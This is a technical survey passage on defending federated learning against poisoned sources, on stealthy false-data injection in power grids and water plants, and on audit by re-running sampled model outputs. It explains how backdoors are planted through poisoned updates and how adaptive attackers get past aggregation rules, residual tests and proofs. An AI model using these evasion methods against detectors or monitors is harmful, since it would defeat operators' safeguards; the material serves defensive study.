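Suppose five sources send the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter. The ordinary average is 10.82. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.1, and works as long as most sources are honest. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.1. It relies on the operator dropping at least as many values at each end as there are compromised sources, so the operator has to guess an upper limit on that number.

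A size limit, also known as norm clipping, treats the update $u$ as a whole. If its length exceeds a limit $\eta$, the server shrinks it:

$$u' = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The assumption is that some value of $\eta$ is small enough to contain an attacker and still large enough for the model to learn.

Krum, a rule from 2017, picks one update and discards the others. For $n$ sources, of which at most $m$ are compromised, it gives each update the score

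$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-m-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score, the one in the densest neighbourhood, becomes the new shared update. Krum requires $2m+2 < n$ and assumes that honest updates lie closer together than malicious ones. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

All these rules can reduce accuracy. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested a case in which nine of 20 sources were compromised. The coordinate-wise median produced a model with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent from averaging only the honest sources' updates.

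The rules also don't identify which source is manipulated, because a source can have many values trimmed without any manipulation. With five honest sources and one value trimmed at each end, the trimmed mean discards two values in five, so each source loses about 40 percent of its values.

Nor do the rules stop small shifts. In the example above, the four honest values have a median of 1.05, and the fifth source can move it anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1. That is very little, but the attacker can choose the direction for every parameter. A shift of $\varepsilon$ in each of eleven million parameters adds up to a total distance of

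$$\varepsilon\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}300\,\varepsilon$$

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of a related rule, median of means, to this accumulation. Median of means averages the updates in random groups, then takes the median of the group averages.

### Methods that name a source

To identify a suspicious source, the server needs a standard for honest updates, which different detectors get from different places. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, get it from public data. Their server trains a reference model on these data and records the activity in its last hidden layer. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise such activity. When a source submits its parameters, the server loads them into the reference model, runs public test data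 through it, and counts how often the auditor flags the activity as unfamiliar.

| Method | How it finds a suspect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Unfamiliar internal activity on public test data | The public data cover every class, and nobody has poisoned them |
| FLTrust | An update that points away from one the server trained itself | The server has a small trusted dataset like the sources' data |
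| FoolsGold | Several sources whose updates point the same way | Attackers resemble one another more than honest sources do |
| FLDetector | An update far from what the source's history predicts | Honest sources change predictably after a warm-up period |

Setting the cut-off for excluding a source is difficult even in small networks. Zatsarenko, Chuprov and colleagues (*Trust-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Edge Learning*, 2024) divided bank transactions among ten sources by bank and falsified the fraud labels at two of them. Their method scores each source from 0 to 1 by how far its model lies from the centre of the main cluster. After the first round, both compromised sources scored 0, but two honest ones scored 0.11 and 0.16. An operator who excluded every source below 0.2 would have removed these two honest sources along with the two compromised ones.

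### MESAS: six measurements and a loop

A detector that relies on one measurement invites the attacker to make that measurement look normal. MESAS, the method that Krauß and Dmitrienko proposed, uses six, which the server takes for each submitted model as a whole and for each of its layers:

- the straight-line distance from the current shared model
- the angle between the two models, expressed as cosine distance
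- the number of parameters that increased during training
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change in any parameter
- the smallest change other than zero

For each measurement, the server finds the median over all sources and lists the distances from the median to the values above it and, separately, to the values below it. If all the sources are honest, the two lists should look similar. Compromised sources tend to fall on one side of the median and widen the spread there. A t-test compares the means of the lists, Levene's test their variances, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test their whole distributions. A fourth check looks for any source more than three standard deviations out.

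When a test gives a significant result, the server splits the values of that measurement into two clusters and marks the sources in the smaller one. After going through all the measurements, it removes the marked sources and repeats the process with the rest until no test gives a significant result. Repeating the process allows the server to remove two different attacks in the same round, even if the cruder one at first hides the other.

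In the main experiment, 20 sources trained ResNet-18 on small photographs in ten classes. Nine sources were compromised, the most that still leaves an honest majority. They put a trigger on a tenth of their images. With plain averaging, the resulting model responded to the trigger 42.9 percent of the time. MESAS reduced this to 1.85 percent, the same as averaging only the honest sources. When the sources held randomly different mixtures of classes, the rate was 77.4 percent with plain averaging and 2.4 percent with MESAS. The other defences left the backdoor working 53 to 90 percent of the time, and five of them did worse than plain averaging, presumably because they excluded honest sources with unusual data. MESAS took about 24 seconds per round, compared with six for Krum.

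The designers also tried to defeat their own method. They could make a poisoned model look normal in both distances and in the largest and smallest change, but then the variance or the count of increased parameters revealed the poisoning. The count is difficult to fake by training because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count changes in whole steps.

MESAS does remove honest sources. In one experiment it excluded about nine of the eleven, and in another five, although it also removed all the poisoned models both times. The number of tests makes this a standing risk. For a network with 18 layers, six measurements on every layer and on the whole model, with four tests each, come to

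$$19 \times 6 \times 4 = 456$$

tests per pass, and at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, honest updates would trigger between four and five of them. The thresholds must therefore be much stricter. Krauß and Dmitrienko name the choice of significance levels as the method's main limitation, since an unfamiliar task may need different ones.

### FedRR: ranks that need no threshold for each task

*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (Xie, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes FedRR, a method that sets the false alarm rate in advance. Honest updates contain millions of numbers but vary mostly along a few directions, and FedRR relies on this pattern.

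The server spends the first 50 rounds learning these directions by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of parameters that account for most of the variation. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, it then reduces each new update $u$ to one number, the length of the part that the directions do not explain:

$$r = \|u - BB^\top u\|$$

Nobody knows how $r$ should be distributed during training, so the server keeps only its rank $R$ among the $K$ sources. If all sources are honest and have the same kind of data, every order of ranks is equally likely, whatever the model or the task. The server converts the rank to a bell-curve value, using a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 to smooth out the steps,

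$$Z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{R-U}{K}\right)$$

and adds it to a running total for that source:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - d/2)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ is a small constant that pulls the total back towards zero. The server raises an alarm when any source's total exceeds a limit $H$, which it finds beforehand by simulating random rankings.

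With five sources, a source that ranks highest every time has an average $Z$ of 1.40. If $d$ is 0.5, its total grows by 1.15 per round and passes the limit of 3.28 after about three rounds. FedRR came close to that in experiments with one of five sources compromised, needing between 4.1 and 5.1 rounds on average, even when the attacker had falsified only one label in 250. The same procedure applied to the plain length of the updates needed about eight rounds to detect falsified data and 21 to 22 to detect noise added to the parameters.

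Xie and colleagues set the false alarm rate at one every 30 rounds to keep the computing time down. A 300-round training run would then have about ten false alarms. A stricter limit would delay detection.

The guarantee also depends on every source having the same kind of data. An honest clinic with unusual patients could rank highest in most rounds, and its total would then grow as fast as an attacker's. Xie and colleagues call this a major limitation. The method also requires that no attacker be active in the first 50 rounds. FedRR was built for attacks on overall accuracy, so its results provide little evidence about backdoors.

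### Attackers who know the rule

In the 2023 experiments with MESAS and FedRR, the methods' designers chose the attacks. In 2025, Fenaux and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, which knows the rule and its settings and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. They looked for the smallest number of compromised sources, out of 20, that could plant a backdoor in ResNet-18.

| Defence | Compromised sources needed | Success of the backdoor |
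|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% |
| Size limit | 1 | 90.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, cuts the rest to at most the median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics combines three distances and keeps the 30 percent of updates with the lowest scores. It held out longest, which fits the argument for using several measurements. But it weights each chosen update by the number of records the source claims to have, so a compromised source that passes the filter can claim a huge number and almost replace the shared model.

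Few real attackers could read the other sources' updates before sending their own, so most might need more compromised sources than the table shows. Fenaux and colleagues did not test MESAS, so the evidence that it withstands an adaptive attacker still comes from its designers' own attempts to defeat it.

The paper explains the failures by how far a malicious update departs from the honest ones. Filters and limits stop large departures but must let small ones through so that the model can learn. By contrast, briefly retraining the finished model on clean data erases a weakly planted backdoor but not a strong one. Retraining, the size limit and Krum each failed against a single compromised source when used alone. The best three combinations of a filter with retraining on 2,000 trusted images, 4 percent of the training data, survived every attack in the tests, with up to eight of the 20 sources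 compromised. However, if the retraining erases a small manipulation that the filter missed, the operator never learns which source sent it, and the source can try again in the next round.

Judging sources by their updates is harder when honest sources differ from one another. *DP2Guard* (2025), a scheme that combines privacy protection with detection, reports tests with 40 percent of sources compromised and different data at each source. On the same photographs, plain averaging fell below 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, and Multi-Krum fell below 24 percent. The new scheme reached 64.5 percent. The tests used an established attack that did not target the new scheme's rule, so this figure may not hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

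*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, advises operators to filter model updates more cautiously when sources differ, and to add a trusted signal, such as a validation dataset, when they differ strongly. More cautious filtering also makes it easier for an attacker to get manipulated updates through.

### When the server sees only the sum

A single update can expose a patient's data, so many systems use secure aggregation to hide each update from the server. Each pair of sources agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

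Say three hospitals have the values 2, 5 and 1. The first and second agree on a mask of 7, the first and third on 4, and the second and third on 9. The first sends $2+7+4=13$, the second $5-7+9=7$, and the third $1-4-9=-12$. The server adds these up and gets the correct sum, 8, but cannot tell what each hospital contributed. Real systems do this for every parameter, with arithmetic that makes each masked number look completely random. They can also cancel the masks of a source that drops out.

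The sum would also be 8 if the values were 2, 95 and −89. Krum, MESAS and FedRR all need the individual updates, and even a median cannot be computed from a sum. One solution is to run the detector inside protected hardware that the server's operator cannot look into, though the sources must then trust the hardware. Krauß and Dmitrienko mention an existing version of Krum that works this way and see no obstacle in principle for MESAS, though it would run more slowly.

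Another solution uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement about a hidden number without learning the number. The systems RoFL and ACORN combine these proofs with secure aggregation. A source first commits to its update in encrypted form, so it cannot change the update later. It then sends a proof that the hidden update is no longer than the limit $\eta$, and the server checks the proof before accepting the sum. Fenaux and colleagues point out that size limits suit this approach because they can be proved efficiently. Proving that an update would pass all the tests in MESAS would be far more complicated.

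A size limit does not check the direction of an update. With 20 sources and a limit of 1, one compromised source can move the average by at most 0.05 per round, but over 100 rounds in the same direction it can move the average by a total of 5. Training on honest data counteracts this movement, but not necessarily when the source is adding a backdoor, because honest data do not contain the trigger. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, a single compromised source defeated every limit that was loose enough for the model to learn. The resulting model was 88 percent accurate on ordinary images, so its performance would not have aroused suspicion.

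The proof also does not show that the update came from real data. A source that trains correctly on readings from a heated thermometer can send a short update with a valid proof. False data can get through even when the server has access to each update. In a water-plant experiment, several update rules let fabricated sensor readings pass.

### Asking other sources to check

Unlike the server, the sources have real data to test a model on. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) has the sources check one another's updates.

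The server shuffles the updates and averages them in small groups to produce one trial model per group. It sends each trial model to a few sources that did not contribute to it. They run it on their own data and report, for each class, whether it classifies their records correctly. If three sources check a model, one negative report halves the group's weight in the shared model, and two or more reduce it to zero. If the sources hold different classes, each first reports to the server which classes it has enough examples of, and checks only those.

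Most of the overhead comes from sending the trial models to the checkers. In the test setup, 50 sources trained in each round, and the server formed ten trial models and sent each to three checkers, making 30 transfers per round. These transfers total 110 megabytes for a 3.67-megabyte model and 190 megabytes for a 6.34-megabyte model. For a model a thousand times larger, the same scheme would need more than 100 gigabytes per round. Running the checks takes much less computation than training.

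Compromised sources can also be checkers. With ten compromised sources among 100, Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a poisoned trial model goes only to malicious checkers at 0.0003. With 40 compromised, three randomly chosen checkers would all be malicious about 6 percent of the time. False complaints are a more immediate problem, because even with ten compromised sources, about 27 percent of trial models would have at least one malicious checker, which could halve an honest group's weight by complaining falsely.

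Smaller groups make a poisoned update easier to spot, but they reveal more about each member to the checkers, so the server adds random noise to the trial models. Moderate noise did not noticeably impair detection. Since the checkers see only group averages, the scheme could in principle work with secure aggregation inside each group, but the server could then trace a complaint only to a group of five, in which four sources may be honest.

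The checks work only if the attack lowers accuracy on the checkers' data. Zhao and colleagues argue that it will, because an attacker has to enlarge a poisoned update for it to still have an effect after averaging, and the enlarged update makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They exclude backdoors with an artificial trigger because, they argue, an attacker could not place the trigger in an honest user's inputs. But a counterfeiter who submits his own chips for inspection can put the trigger on them, and no honest checker would have a picture that contains it.

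## Checking whether measurements agree with one another

False training data can produce an ordinary model update, so an operator can't tell from the updates alone whether the readings behind them could have come from a real process. In a power grid or a waterworks, the operator can test this directly by comparing instruments, because the laws of physics link their readings.

If a water tank has a floor of 2 square metres, and 3 cubic metres flow in per hour while 1 flows out, the level must rise by 1 metre an hour. An attacker could take a day of genuine records and delay the inflow column by five minutes, moving its last five minutes to the start. The column would keep the same mean, variance and histogram, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column would not detect the change. But the level would now start to rise five minutes before the records show any water flowing in.

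These checks are also less likely to flag an honest source just because it is unusual. A clinic with unusual patients can look like an attacker when its data are compared with other clinics' data, but water flows must obey conservation of mass whatever pumps and customers a waterworks has.

### State estimation in power grids

A grid control centre receives readings of the power flowing along lines and in and out of substations. It uses these readings to estimate the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines meet. In the simplified DC model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The centre uses the estimates to plan generation and to check whether the grid would survive the failure of a component.

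With $m$ readings in the list $z$ and $n$ unknown angles in the list $x$, the model is

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $e$ contains the meter errors, and the matrix $H$ describes how the lines connect the buses and how easily each line carries power. There are more readings than unknowns, so the centre looks for the state that fits them best:

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

The matrix $W$ gives more weight to the more precise meters. The centre then calculates what the meters should have shown in that state and subtracts this from what they did show. The difference is the residual, and the centre raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold:

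$$\|z - H\hat{x}\| > \tau$$

If the meter errors follow a bell curve and each is expressed in units of its standard deviation, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. The centre can therefore look up the threshold for any false alarm rate. According to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026), tests on residuals remain the main way to detect false measurements in practical grid operation.

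### A false reading that fits

Suppose three identical lines connect the substations A, B and C in a triangle. The angle differences add up along the route from A through B to C, so the flows must do the same:

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} = P_{AC}$$

The true flows are 30, 20 and 50 megawatts, and each meter has a standard error of 1 megawatt. The meters read 31, 20 and 50, so the first two add up to 1 megawatt more than the third. The estimate spreads this mismatch evenly over the three meters, which gives a residual of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. This is below the threshold of 2.58 for a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

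| Readings | A to B | B to C | A to C | Residual | Estimated flow, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 31 | 20 | 50 | 0.58 | 30.7 |
| A to B raised by 12 | 43 | 20 | 50 | 7.51 | 38.7 |
| A to B raised by 12, B to C lowered by 12 | 43 | 8 | 50 | 0.58 | 42.7 |

Changing one meter sets off the alarm. Changing two meters in step does more damage to the estimate and leaves the residual exactly where it was. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works in any grid that follows the linear model. The attacker picks any false change $c$ in the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate then moves by $c$, and the two changes cancel:

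$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

A stricter threshold would not help, because the attack does not change the number that the test compares with the threshold. Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the falsified readings correspond to a state that the grid could really be in. In that state, substation B of the triangle draws 35 megawatts instead of 11.

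Accidental faults rarely have this form. For a standard test network with 14 buses, *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) counts 54 measurements, so there are 54 independent directions in which they can change. Only 13 of these leave the residual unchanged. A random error almost always has some component in the other 41, so the test works well against broken meters.

Liu and colleagues found that if an attacker can choose which meters to compromise, four are enough to falsify some part of the state in each of five test networks, the largest of which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Each bus connects to only a few others, so a false angle at one bus affects few readings. Falsifying a particular angle took at most ten meters in most cases. An attack is harder when the attacker can use only the meters that happen to be accessible. With a random 30 percent of the meters in the largest network, an attack was possible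 about 60 percent of the time.

The attacker must also know $H$, which power companies usually keep secret. Liu and colleagues thought it careless to rely on that secrecy, because a commercial mapping system already covered every power plant and major substation in North America.

### Protecting selected meters

If the attacker cannot change the meters on the lines from A to B and from A to C, they can only change the third meter in the triangle, and that change shows up in the residual. Protecting one meter is not enough, because the attacker can still change the other two in a coordinated way.

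In general, the protected readings must be enough to determine the whole state by themselves. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The set contains as many readings as there are state variables, or 299 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus network. The paper also considers verifying some state variables independently.

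Few operators can secure a quarter of their meters at once. Dán and Sandberg therefore calculate, for each reading, the fewest meters an attacker would have to corrupt to falsify it unnoticed. One of their algorithms lists the attacks that require corrupting the fewest meters, protects the meter that appears in most of them, and repeats this until the operator can protect no more. The method in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) also chooses meters one at a time, because finding the best set in a large grid would take too much computation.

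Securing a whole substation protects all its meters at once, so far fewer units need to be secured. Full protection requires every substation to be secured or next to one that is, although this condition alone doesn't guarantee it. Dán and Sandberg have encryption in mind, which protects a reading on its way to the control centre but doesn't stop a physically rigged meter from sending a false one.

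Operators can also change the grid so that the attacker's copy of $H$ goes out of date. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes devices that adjust the reactance of a line, the property that determines how much power takes that route. If the operator raises the reactance between B and C by a fifth, the relation in the triangle becomes

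$$P_{AB} + 1.2\,P_{BC} = P_{AC}$$

An attacker who still shifts 12 megawatts according to the old relation now leaves a mismatch of 2.4 megawatts. This is small compared with the meter errors, so the test would detect it only about 10 percent of the time. A shift of 40 megawatts would set off the alarm about 96 percent of the time. The paper warns that an attacker with partial or delayed knowledge of the settings could learn from observation how the operator varies them.

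Attackers may not need $H$ if they can train a neural network on old measurements to generate plausible false ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that such data can pass existing detectors and still differ statistically from normal measurements, because the residuals contain too little noise. The usual alarm reacts only to residuals that are too large, so an operator would also have to test for suspiciously small ones. That test would not catch an attacker who adds $Hc$ to live readings, because those readings keep their genuine noise.

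### Learning the relations of a water plant

Power engineers can write down $H$ from the plan of the network. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) instead had a program learn the relations between measurements from a plant's own records, and used them to decide which sources may take part in federated learning.

In this scenario, ten water plants jointly train a model to detect attacks. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs readings poorly when they are unlike its training data, and a large error raises an alarm. The attacker controls three of the ten plants and includes recordings of certain attacks in their training data as normal operation. The shared model learns to reconstruct these attacks well, so it no longer raises an alarm when they happen.

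The main data came from SWaT, a small working treatment plant built for research, with 51 sensors, pumps and valves. The ten "plants" were ten stretches of its attack-free recording, each with 4,734 rows at five-second intervals.

The program looks for two kinds of relation. One links a pump or valve to a flow meter: a running pump moves roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump moves none. The program keeps such a relation if the on and off states split the flow readings into two narrow groups, and it ignores the moments of switching. The other kind is a tank balance:

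$$\Delta L = \sum_j a_j F_j + c$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the tank's level over five seconds, the $F_j$ are flows, and $c$ accounts for leaks and sensor bias. The program estimates the coefficients $a_j$ by a regression on all the flow meters in the plant, with a penalty that removes meters that contribute little. It keeps the balance equation if the equation explains at least 60 percent of the variation in the level changes.

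Honest readings never satisfy the relations perfectly. Let $r_j$ be the gap between a reading and the value that relation $j$ predicts. The tolerance is

$$\varepsilon_j = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}(|r_j|)$$

where $Q_{0.999}$ is the size that 99.9 percent of the gaps stay below in a separate stretch of clean data. If that size is 2 millimetres for a tank balance, the tolerance is 3 millimetres. A row counts as a violation if it exceeds the tolerance of any relation that applies to it. The server excludes a source from the round if more than 1 percent of its rows are violations.

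This check rejected none of 25 honest datasets: ten from SWaT, ten from a water distribution testbed called WADI, and five from a simulated city network called BATADAL. The result is encouraging, but even 25 independent successes would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 11 percent, and these were not independent because datasets from the same network shared equipment. The dataset with the most violations had them in 0.51 percent of its rows, so a limit of 0.5 percent would have rejected it.

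Fabricated data produced far more violations. Delaying the record of the pumps and valves, much as in the tank example, broke relations in 28 to 97 percent of rows on average, depending on the network and the set of relations. The delay was five minutes in SWaT and WADI and seven hours in BATADAL, which has only one row per hour.

### Seven aggregation rules without the check

Nijsse and colleagues tested whether the server needed such a check by training the shared model with plain averaging and with six defences from the literature on model updates. They tried four kinds of false data: replayed attacks, delayed pump and valve records, shuffled pump and valve states, and small changes optimised to do damage. They measured targeted recall, the share of readings from the chosen attacks that the finished model flags.

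| Aggregation rule | Updates from false data that it admitted | Targeted recall lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Size limit | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| FoolsGold | 73 to 100% | 4.0 with delayed records, 6.0 with optimised changes |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8 to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

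Krum admitted none of the false updates but still had the largest loss, because it also discards all but one of the honest updates in each round. FLTrust did best, but it needs trusted data on the server.

The model's overall F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, did not fall under plain averaging, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed a problem.

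The check on relations rejected all the false datasets in this comparison, but it accepted every source that trained on honest data and then tampered with its update, for instance by reversing the update's sign. Several aggregation rules limit this kind of tampering, so an operator needs both the check and such a rule.

### Data that break no relation

The check can detect a recorded attack only if the attack breaks one of the relations. With its standard settings, the program found five relations, which detected 12 of the 35 attacks in SWaT's records. Looser settings gave nine relations, which detected 20. The share of attack rows detected rose more sharply, from 10 to 82 percent, mostly because of one ten-hour attack that moved water between stages of the plant. That attack broke none of the original five relations but broke one of the added tank balances in 89 percent of its rows.

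Nijsse and colleagues introduced the looser settings after the first five relations missed this attack. The figure of 20 is therefore partly due to the settings being adjusted to the attacks used for testing, and they may do less well on attacks nobody has recorded yet.

In the WADI network, nobody meters what consumers draw, so the program found no reliable tank balances. It did find seven pump and valve relations, which detected 3 of 14 attacks. In HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found only three weak balances, because the pumps and valves hardly ever switched during normal operation and the plant has no tanks of the right kind. The check then accepted every dataset, fabricated or not. An operator can at least run the program on clean records beforehand to see whether it finds enough to check.

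Genuine data spliced together out of order also passes consistency checks. When the researchers cut genuine recordings into twelve blocks and reordered them, the measurements within each block still fit the physics, and the expected relations failed only at the joins, in 0.12 to 0.36 percent of rows. A source could likewise replay last week's genuine readings to hide what is happening today. Detecting this requires evidence of where and when each reading originated, such as a signed time stamp from the instrument.

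### An attacker who knows the relations

Nijsse and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows all the relations and tolerances. This attacker starts from the recorded attacks and changes the sensor readings as little as possible until they satisfy the relations with a 5 percent margin, leaving the on and off states of pumps and valves unchanged. With nine relations, 38 of 60 adjusted datasets passed the check. On average, the check excluded only 1.1 of the three compromised sources.

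The adjusted attacks did less damage, though, because satisfying the relations distorted the readings. In one dataset, a flow meter showed −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple limit on plausible readings would probably catch. The researchers expressed the effect as the share of lost recall that the model regained:

$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{checked}}}{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{unchecked}}}$$

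$R_{\text{honest}}$ is the targeted recall when only the seven honest sources train. $R_{\text{unchecked}}$ is the recall when the attacker sends unadjusted data and there is no check, and $R_{\text{checked}}$ is the recall when the attacker adjusts the data and the check is in place. Under plain averaging, the three values were 19.8, 13.3 and 18.6 percent, so the model regained 82 percent of the lost recall. The pooled figure for five aggregation rules was 78 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 97.

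In absolute terms, the model detected only about a fifth of the targeted readings even without an attack, and the poisoning reduced this to about an eighth. Having to adjust the data accounted for 55 of the 78 percent, and excluding sources accounted for the rest. With only five relations, excluding sources made no significant difference.

A more capable attacker would look for the most damaging data that satisfy the relations, and would also shape the resulting update to get past the aggregation rule. Nijsse and colleagues describe this as a stronger threat but did not test it.

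### A proof over 32 rows

The check needs the plant's readings, which federated learning is supposed to keep private. Nijsse and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the source gives a zero-knowledge proof that its data satisfy the relations.

The source commits to a batch of 1,024 rows by sending the server a fingerprint of it, which lets the source prove later that a given row belongs to the batch. Once all the fingerprints have arrived, the server sends out a random number that determines which 32 rows each source must account for. The source then proves that these rows belong to the batch and that at most one of them is a violation. The server waits for the fingerprints because a source that knew the 32 rows in advance could falsify the others.

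Producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on a laptop-class processor, and the server verified it in 0.29 seconds. Honest batches passed 98.5 percent of the time. The proof failed for 99.8 percent of the random samples from two falsified batches, but more than a fifth of the rows in those batches were violations.

Checking a sample is much less strict than the 1 percent limit. If 2 percent of the rows in a batch are violations, the chance that the sample contains at most one of them is about 87 percent. If 5 percent are violations, the batch still passes about half the time.

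The proof also does not show that the source trained on the batch. The server receives a fingerprint, a proof and a model update, but nothing connects the update to the fingerprint or the proof. A source can therefore use a batch of honest readings for the proof and train on falsified ones. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either a zero-knowledge proof of the training itself, which would take far more computation, or repeating the training in randomly chosen rounds, which would require the source to reveal its data.

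### Which sources to verify first

Auditing a source or protecting its meter costs money, so an operator has to decide where to start. Dán and Sandberg can rank the meters in a power grid because they know $H$. Many monitors have no such matrix because a program has learned both the relations in the data and the model that uses it. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this case in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*.

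They consider a group of sources $M$ that an attacker might control and ask how much the residual must change for each unit of harm to the model's output. For small manipulations $b$, let $J_M b$ be the change in the residual and $u_M^\top b$ the change in the output. The score, which they call the visibility margin, is

$$\Gamma_M = \min_{u_M^\top b = 1} \|J_M b\|$$

In the triangle of power lines, let the harm be the error in the estimated flow from A to B. An attacker who controls only the meter on that line and raises its reading by 1 megawatt moves the estimate by 0.67 and the residual by 0.58, so the margin is 0.58/0.67, or 0.87. An attacker who also controls the meter from B to C can leave the residual unchanged, so the margin is zero. The groups with the lowest margins come first in the ranking. Since a low margin doesn't prove that an attack would succeed, the operator then tests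 each group with simulated attacks on the complete system.

The main experiment used 2,205 operating cycles of a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Models estimated the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector measured deviations in eight combinations of readings that hardly vary in normal operation. It had a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent and flagged 82.8 percent of random falsifications of a single channel, which would look good in a conventional test. But Chebolu and colleagues also paired groups of one to four channels with each of the four estimates. In 64.7 percent of these pairs, an attacker could change the estimate with no first-order effect on the deviations the detector measured. A detector that used all 85 combinations had no such pairs.

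The risk depends on what the operator uses the data for. For one pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin was about 450 times smaller for the accumulator estimate than for the cooler estimate. A simulated attack changed the accumulator estimate about 160 times as much as the cooler estimate.

To test the ranking, the researchers set aside 680 cases. In 94 of them, a simulated attack could make a worn component appear healthier than it was without raising an alarm. The table shows the median number of these failures that each order of checking found across five divisions of the data.

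| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Largest effect on the estimate first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ten random checks would find 1.4 failures on average, so finding none was partly bad luck. By 100 checks, the margin's lead over random order had shrunk to two failures. Ranking only by the effect on the estimate, which ignores the detector, worked about as well as ranking by the margin throughout.

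The margin also ranked weak points in two neural-network detectors, GDN and TranAD, which had no complete blind spots. But it describes only small changes around one typical state. Across all states and attacks on the hydraulic rig, its correlation with actual harm was close to zero (−0.075), so Chebolu and colleagues recommend it only for deciding what to check first.

The attacker does not need an exact copy of the system. Attacks designed on substitute models, some trained on as little as a tenth of the data, kept between about a third and all of their effect on the real system.

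Unlike a simple ranking by effect, the margin shows which changes the detector misses and therefore where another check would help. In a second dataset, on crop yields in Indian districts, the sources were rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser use and acreage. Of the 31 groups of these five sources, six could change the predicted yield undetected by a simple linear detector. An independent check on fertiliser use reduced that number to two, and adding a check on acreage reduced it to zero.

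## Re-running a random sample of the processing

Whoever runs the model can manipulate the processing without changing the data, by substituting a model that needs less compute, skipping part of the training or overwriting the result. Parallel monitoring is used to detect such changes. Repeating all the processing takes a lot of compute, so most designs re-run only a random sample.

In much of the research, the suspect is a company that runs models for others, and its customer does the checking. The steps are the same when an organisation checks its own systems for intruders or dishonest staff:

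1. The main system processes each item and commits to a record of it: the input, the model version, the settings, the random seed and the output.
2. After the commitment, a random draw picks the items to check.
3. The reference system re-runs those items from the recorded inputs.
4. A program measures how far the new result lies from the recorded one and compares the difference with a tolerance, which allows for harmless numerical differences.
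5. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, the operator checks more items.

### Committing to a record

The commitment can be a digital fingerprint of the record, as in the water-plant proofs. This is usually a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the record. The main system gives the hash to someone the attacker does not control. To cover many records at once, the system hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. About twenty further hashes are enough to prove that a particular record belongs to a set of a million.

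*Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. A model scores a company's payments for fraud, and the system records each score and the main reasons for it before any manager can approve the payment. Recording takes three to five seconds and usually costs less than a cent. In a simulated attack, a finance manager approved five payments, worth $50,000 in total, to a vendor he controlled, although the model had flagged all five. The warnings remained on the ledger, whereas he could have deleted them from an ordinary system.

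Wang acknowledges that an attacker who controls the server running the model can still record false scores in the ledger. Someone has to re-run the model to discover that it never produced those scores.

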